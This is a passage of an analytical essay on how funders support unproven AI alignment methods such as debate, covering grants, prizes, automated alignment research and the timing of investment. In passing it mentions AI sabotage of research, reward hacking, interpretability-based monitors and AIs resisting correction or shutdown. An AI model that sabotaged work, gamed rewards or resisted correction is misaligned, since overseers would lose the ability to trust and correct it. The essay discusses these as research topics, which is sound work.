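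Nobody in that test had to decide which problems were worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, which gave a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model may have done no better than chance. The researchers could also be wrong about which proposals will succeed, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard. Still, a funder who hopes to let AI choose alignment projects has little reason to do so yet.

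Google DeepMind's statements about its own progress seem inconsistent. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it said some parts of the research were becoming automated, with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

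Both statements could be true. AI might do a large share of the work without making the whole process much faster if slower steps hold up progress. Things may also have changed in the weeks between them. The safety report is better evidence of speed because it addresses the overall rate directly, while an executive discussing a series of successful releases may use "major factor" loosely. The report also shows that METR's estimate for Anthropic may not apply to the whole industry.

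These figures describe progress in making models more capable. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a two-year alignment project takes one year. But the deadlines also arrive in half the time, so the project is no more likely to be ready. For $a$ to be high, AI has to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up the work that makes alignment urgent.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which four researchers at UK AISI published in May 2026, gives reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, test it and adjust, but alignment researchers have to make many judgements that nobody can easily check, such as whether results from a small model apply to a large one. Reviewers are especially likely to miss an AI's mistakes in these judgements, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work.

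Combining evidence is another problem. Suppose ten studies suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in twenty. Copies of the same AI are likely to share assumptions, and someone reading hundreds of their papers may not notice the ones they share.

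This affects the calculation because a wrong answer that everyone believes can be worse than no answer. Suppose AI-assisted work wrongly approved 5% of the doomed methods, each mistake did 100 units of harm, and slower human-led work avoided these mistakes. Waiting would then be worth about 5 units less, and with the original dates it would be better than the pilot only if $a$ were above 0.77.

Waiting is especially problematic for debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* names scalable oversight, which includes debate, as one of the two main ways to make AI do reliable research on questions that people can't easily check. If developers need something like debate before they can trust AI to do research, they can't rely entirely on AI to develop it. The paper also warns that existing forms of debate don't handle evidence with shared errors, so the method needs more work before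 developers could use it this way. People can test possible solutions now by having non-experts use AI to redo finished research whose results the AI has not seen.

There is no good estimate of $a$. In the 2022 discussion of Leike's post, one commenter put the chance that AI would become better than people at advancing AI before it made comparable progress on alignment at roughly 50-50. That is close to the break-even value of 0.52, but it was a guess about a related question. The newer evidence suggests that the chance is high for proofs and well-defined experiments and much lower for deciding whether a method is safe to rely on. A pilot therefore looks better than waiting under the original dates. Waiting could be better under the closer deadline, even if $a$ is quite low, but a funder who waits still needs someone to prepare the tests and learn how to check the results.

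### A pause of 60 to 90 days

Laws could also allow more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Four such waits before the example's one-year deadline would push it back to 20 to 24 months from now. A two-year project that started today might be ready just in time, but one that began with a half-year pilot would still be late.

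Each wait would also give researchers some time with a new model before its successor was under way. AI would have to make the work 8 to 12 times faster to fit a two-year project into that time, well beyond METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Testing a method that already exists is much more realistic. The comparison of old and new debaters proposed earlier would need about 900 hours of human judging, or ten hours a day for 90 days, divided among the judges. The test would fit into the time available if the questions, software and judges were ready on the first day. A funder would have to pay for that preparation before the model arrived.

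## How alignment funders treat unproven methods

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, is increasing its spending now rather than waiting for more capable models. The funder, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its total for 2026 is on track to pass $1 billion, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is moving quickly partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

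Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million for Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded. Resolution gets a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

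Neither Resolution's announcement nor Coefficient Giving's account mentions any condition about research results. The conditions they describe are about whether Resolution can use the money. A research group could meet them while all its methods were failing, so the arrangement does not qualify as staged funding.

There is a reasonable case for tolerating early failure, as the Howard Hughes institute does, but its scientists face a strict review later. Resolution's nearest equivalent to that review is its next fundraising. The founders originally wanted to raise $100–150 million, then at least ten times as much if they could show "successful exploration of many parallel research investigations". People could easily disagree about what counts as success under that condition.

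Resolution describes its plan as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, but they hope that progress in one area will fill gaps in another. For example, the proofs about debate don't show which strategies training will actually reach, but learning theory and game theory might. Without that, the founders write, debate is useless even if its equilibria are safe.

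A portfolio helps less if its bets can fail together. Suppose there are five bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

But Resolution plans to rely heavily on AI to speed up all of its research. If there is an even chance that this works, and each bet then has a 20% chance of success but otherwise none, the chance of at least one success is

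$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^5) \approx 34\%$$

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a funder should also support some groups whose plans depend less on automated research.

Resolution's founders complain that AI companies make too few kinds of bet, most of them purely empirical. The complaint is somewhat credible because Irving has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, but the founders also compete with the companies for researchers, which gives them a motive to criticise. It is more persuasive that they expect the same pull towards urgent work inside Resolution and plan to resist it partly by supporting other independent organisations.

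Before the grant to Resolution, little philanthropic money went to such work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million in 2024. (Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder.) The Resolution grant is more than 13 times that amount, though it will cover more than one year. Open Philanthropy published a guide to 21 research directions it wanted to fund, including theoretical approaches, so a lack of interest in theory doesn't seem to explain the low figure.

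### Sixty smaller grants

UK AISI took a different approach with the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with partners including governments, charities and companies. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the programme had £27 million in total. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, so even the largest of these grants is far smaller than Resolution's.

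UK AISI published a list of the recipients, but its announcement doesn't show what share of the funding went to theory, scalable oversight or any other research area. It describes three projects in detail. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford will try to make the outcome of training more predictable. The third project, from the nonprofit LawZero, somewhat resembles debate, in that one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI chose these examples to show the range of the programme, so they are weak evidence of how the funding was divided.

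The call for proposals, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, deliberately concentrates on areas that its writers thought the field underrated. Many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI says this reflects what its own teams and collaborators had worked on and shouldn't be read as a ranking of importance, though applicants may have read it as one.

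Several members of the UK AISI team behind the programme went on to found Resolution, so a funder who supports both programmes to spread risk may be relying twice on the same few people's opinion of debate. This overlap isn't surprising in such a small field. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its £27 million, and has no influence over which projects are funded. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for supporting research that would matter even if "today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", which is unusually relevant to methods that don't work yet. OpenAI's own strategy is to release more capable models gradually and learn from the problems that appear, and the grant is a fairly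 cheap hedge against that strategy failing.

OpenAI had made a larger commitment in July 2023, when it created a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In December 2023 it launched $10 million in grants for outside researchers, with scalable oversight among the topics. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its four years. Leike publicly complained about the company's priorities, not about disappointing research. Outside funding protects researchers from this kind of reversal, unless it comes from the same company each year.

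### The pull towards early results

Other decisions in 2026 favoured work that would be useful sooner. On 3 December Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, shifted its focus from explaining them fully to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey reports in "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

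This was reasonable. The team had tried the ambitious approach, and if superintelligence may be only a few years away, an 18-month project is worth more than a five-year one. But if every team reasons this way, only outside funders will be left to pay for methods that need longer.

Small grants also tend to favour quick projects. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to researchers studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The credits pay for computing but not for a researcher's time. The AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body, gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content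 and the evaluation of AI agents, all of which researchers can study in current systems.

A small grant for work on current models can help with future ones. Thinking Machines Lab wants to know how reward hacking changes as models become more capable, and whether early signs can predict it. It also welcomes negative results on whether safety training can survive later tampering. A debate researcher could probably use $50,000 in credits to repeat one of the cheaper experiments on open-weight models of several sizes. This would show how the results change with model size, which a larger funder needs to see.

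Some funders and fellowships deliberately look further ahead. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* asks for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. *Our grantmaking process*, a page from another fund, endorses "hits-based giving", which means accepting a high risk of failure when success would be very valuable. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley, has a theory track for problems that will still matter when AI is far more capable than it is today. But the main programme lasts only ten weeks, and fellows must produce a paper, report or formal result by the end. MATS expects many of them to continue this work afterwards, so someone else has to pay for the longer project.

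Fellowships could show which topics the field is training people to work on. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collected projects from the public lists of MATS and three other fellowships and sorted them by theme, treating each project as a bet. Such counts need some caution because a topic may be common if newcomers can finish a project on it in a few months. Debate training, which needs large amounts of computing and careful tuning, would look less popular than it is.

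### One grantmaker's second thoughts

Most funders don't explain how they judge whether a proposal is promising. Max Harms, who manages a small fund for research on corrigibility, has explained his approach in detail. A corrigible AI helps people correct it or shut it down instead of resisting. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) planned to give away at least $200,000 in its first year, about half as grants and half as prizes. In the first round, Harms received more than 100 applications, totaling about $2.5 million, and awarded $132,000 across eight of them.

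In the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms rates about 75% of applications as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising. Harms often learned more from who the applicant was than from the proposal. This leads to what Harms calls a "streetlamp effect", in which well-known people get too much of the money and outsiders too little.

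Harms then had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, assess 93 of the applications using a draft of Harms's guidelines. The two gave the same rating 73% of the time. Harms points out that rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched Harms's ratings more often. In about a fifth of cases, either Harms or Claude thought the application was promising and the other didn't. Harms reconsidered these cases and usually agreed with Claude, so about one in eight of the original verdicts changed.

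This check was not very independent, because Claude worked from Harms's guidelines and could sometimes see Harms's emails to the applicant. Still, it suggests that first impressions of a proposal's promise are unstable, even when the reader is an expert in a narrow field. A second reader costs little, and the applications most worth rereading are those on which the two readers disagree.

The fund is also unlikely to support theory that seems too esoteric to interest people working on real systems, or methods incompatible with current machine learning. The first criterion might well have excluded early work on debate, which likened judges to polynomial-time programs, though the second would not have, since debate was always meant for trained models.

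### Paying for finished work

Prizes let a funder avoid some of the guesswork by paying for research that already exists. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that the fund gave out $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. It planned to award more than $60,000 in December. Nobody has to apply, and a good piece of work can win again in later years.

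One prize of $14,000 went to Rubi Hudson for a way of constructing goals that let an AI accept changes to them. Harms considered this perhaps the clearest recent advance in the subject, though not a huge leap. Because the research was finished, Harms did not have to guess whether Hudson could write a good paper. But Harms had to judge the method's importance without knowing whether it will make a highly capable AI corrigible, which is still unknown. Awarding prizes for finished research leaves most of this uncertainty in place for any method that depends on more capable models.

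The fund could also avoid the second kind of uncertainty by waiting until researchers had tested the method on capable models. For debate, which was proposed in 2018, that would have meant waiting at least six years. Few people can work that long for a prize they may not win, from a fund that doesn't guarantee it will still exist by then.

Prizes therefore leave out researchers without a salary or savings to live on while they work, and projects with large upfront computing bills. The amounts are also small. Hudson's prize was a little over half the $25,000 that the typical grant applicant requested. Most entrants get nothing. In an earlier contest, AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions on corrigibility and a related problem, and gave seven of them between $5,000 and $16,000 and five others $1,000 each.

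Harms preferred to reward active researchers who were less established, so several of the field's best-known thinkers, including Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, got no prize. People at Harms's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were ineligible because of the conflict of interest.

The fund addresses the problem of living costs by combining a grant to start the work with a prize if it turns out well. Hudson received both, since the fund also gave $20,000 to Hudson's new research group. The fund also encourages investors to pay researchers now in return for a share of any later prize. That could help people without savings, but the investors have to guess which methods will work.

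### What funders don't publish

Funders reveal much less about the proposals they reject than about those they fund. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", and UK AISI turned down more than 700. Without knowing what was in them, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers tend to reject methods that need more capable models. The Corrigibility Research Fund, however, named nine applicants it seriously considered but did not fund, partly so that other funders might support them. One of them, Maryam Ilegbodu, proposed to measure how models respond to correction at different levels of capability, which is the kind of evidence that funders of capability-dependent methods would want.

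Following up these nine and the eight winners would be a start, but it could show only very large differences between the two groups. If six of the winners and three of the nine produced something useful, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The fund now treats applications as public unless the applicant objects. If larger funders did the same, there would soon be enough cases to learn from.

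None of these funders' announcements specifies a research result that would end a grant. Resolution promises to publicise any obstacles it finds, including evidence that alignment is very hard, and gives this as a reason for staying independent of the AI companies. That promise is valuable, but Coefficient Giving can't use it to decide when to stop funding a particular bet, whereas it could use a limit tied to the debaters' skill.

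Funding might also stop for financial reasons. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how much safety funding depends on the value of AI companies, and suspects that several major donors are heavily exposed. This matters especially for capability-dependent methods, because if AI progress stalled and share prices fell, researchers would have to wait longer for suitable models just as their funders had less to give. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if progress stalled. That is true of urgent work, but a funder who had promised to support debate until better models arrived would need reserves.

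No public source also seems to compare which kinds of funding for unproven methods succeed. Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, so it can include only what funders disclose. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, and finds that money and researchers' attention rarely coincide and often arrive years apart. To find out whether funding theory, debate or interpretability was worthwhile, someone would also have to record what each grant was supposed to achieve and whether it did.

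A shortage of staff time is probably partly why nobody has done this. If 30 to 60 grantmakers distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million, and Coefficient Giving names a shortage of staff time as the main limit on its work. Reviewing old grants takes time away from making new ones. But writing a forecast for each new grant, as suggested earlier, would take only an hour or two.
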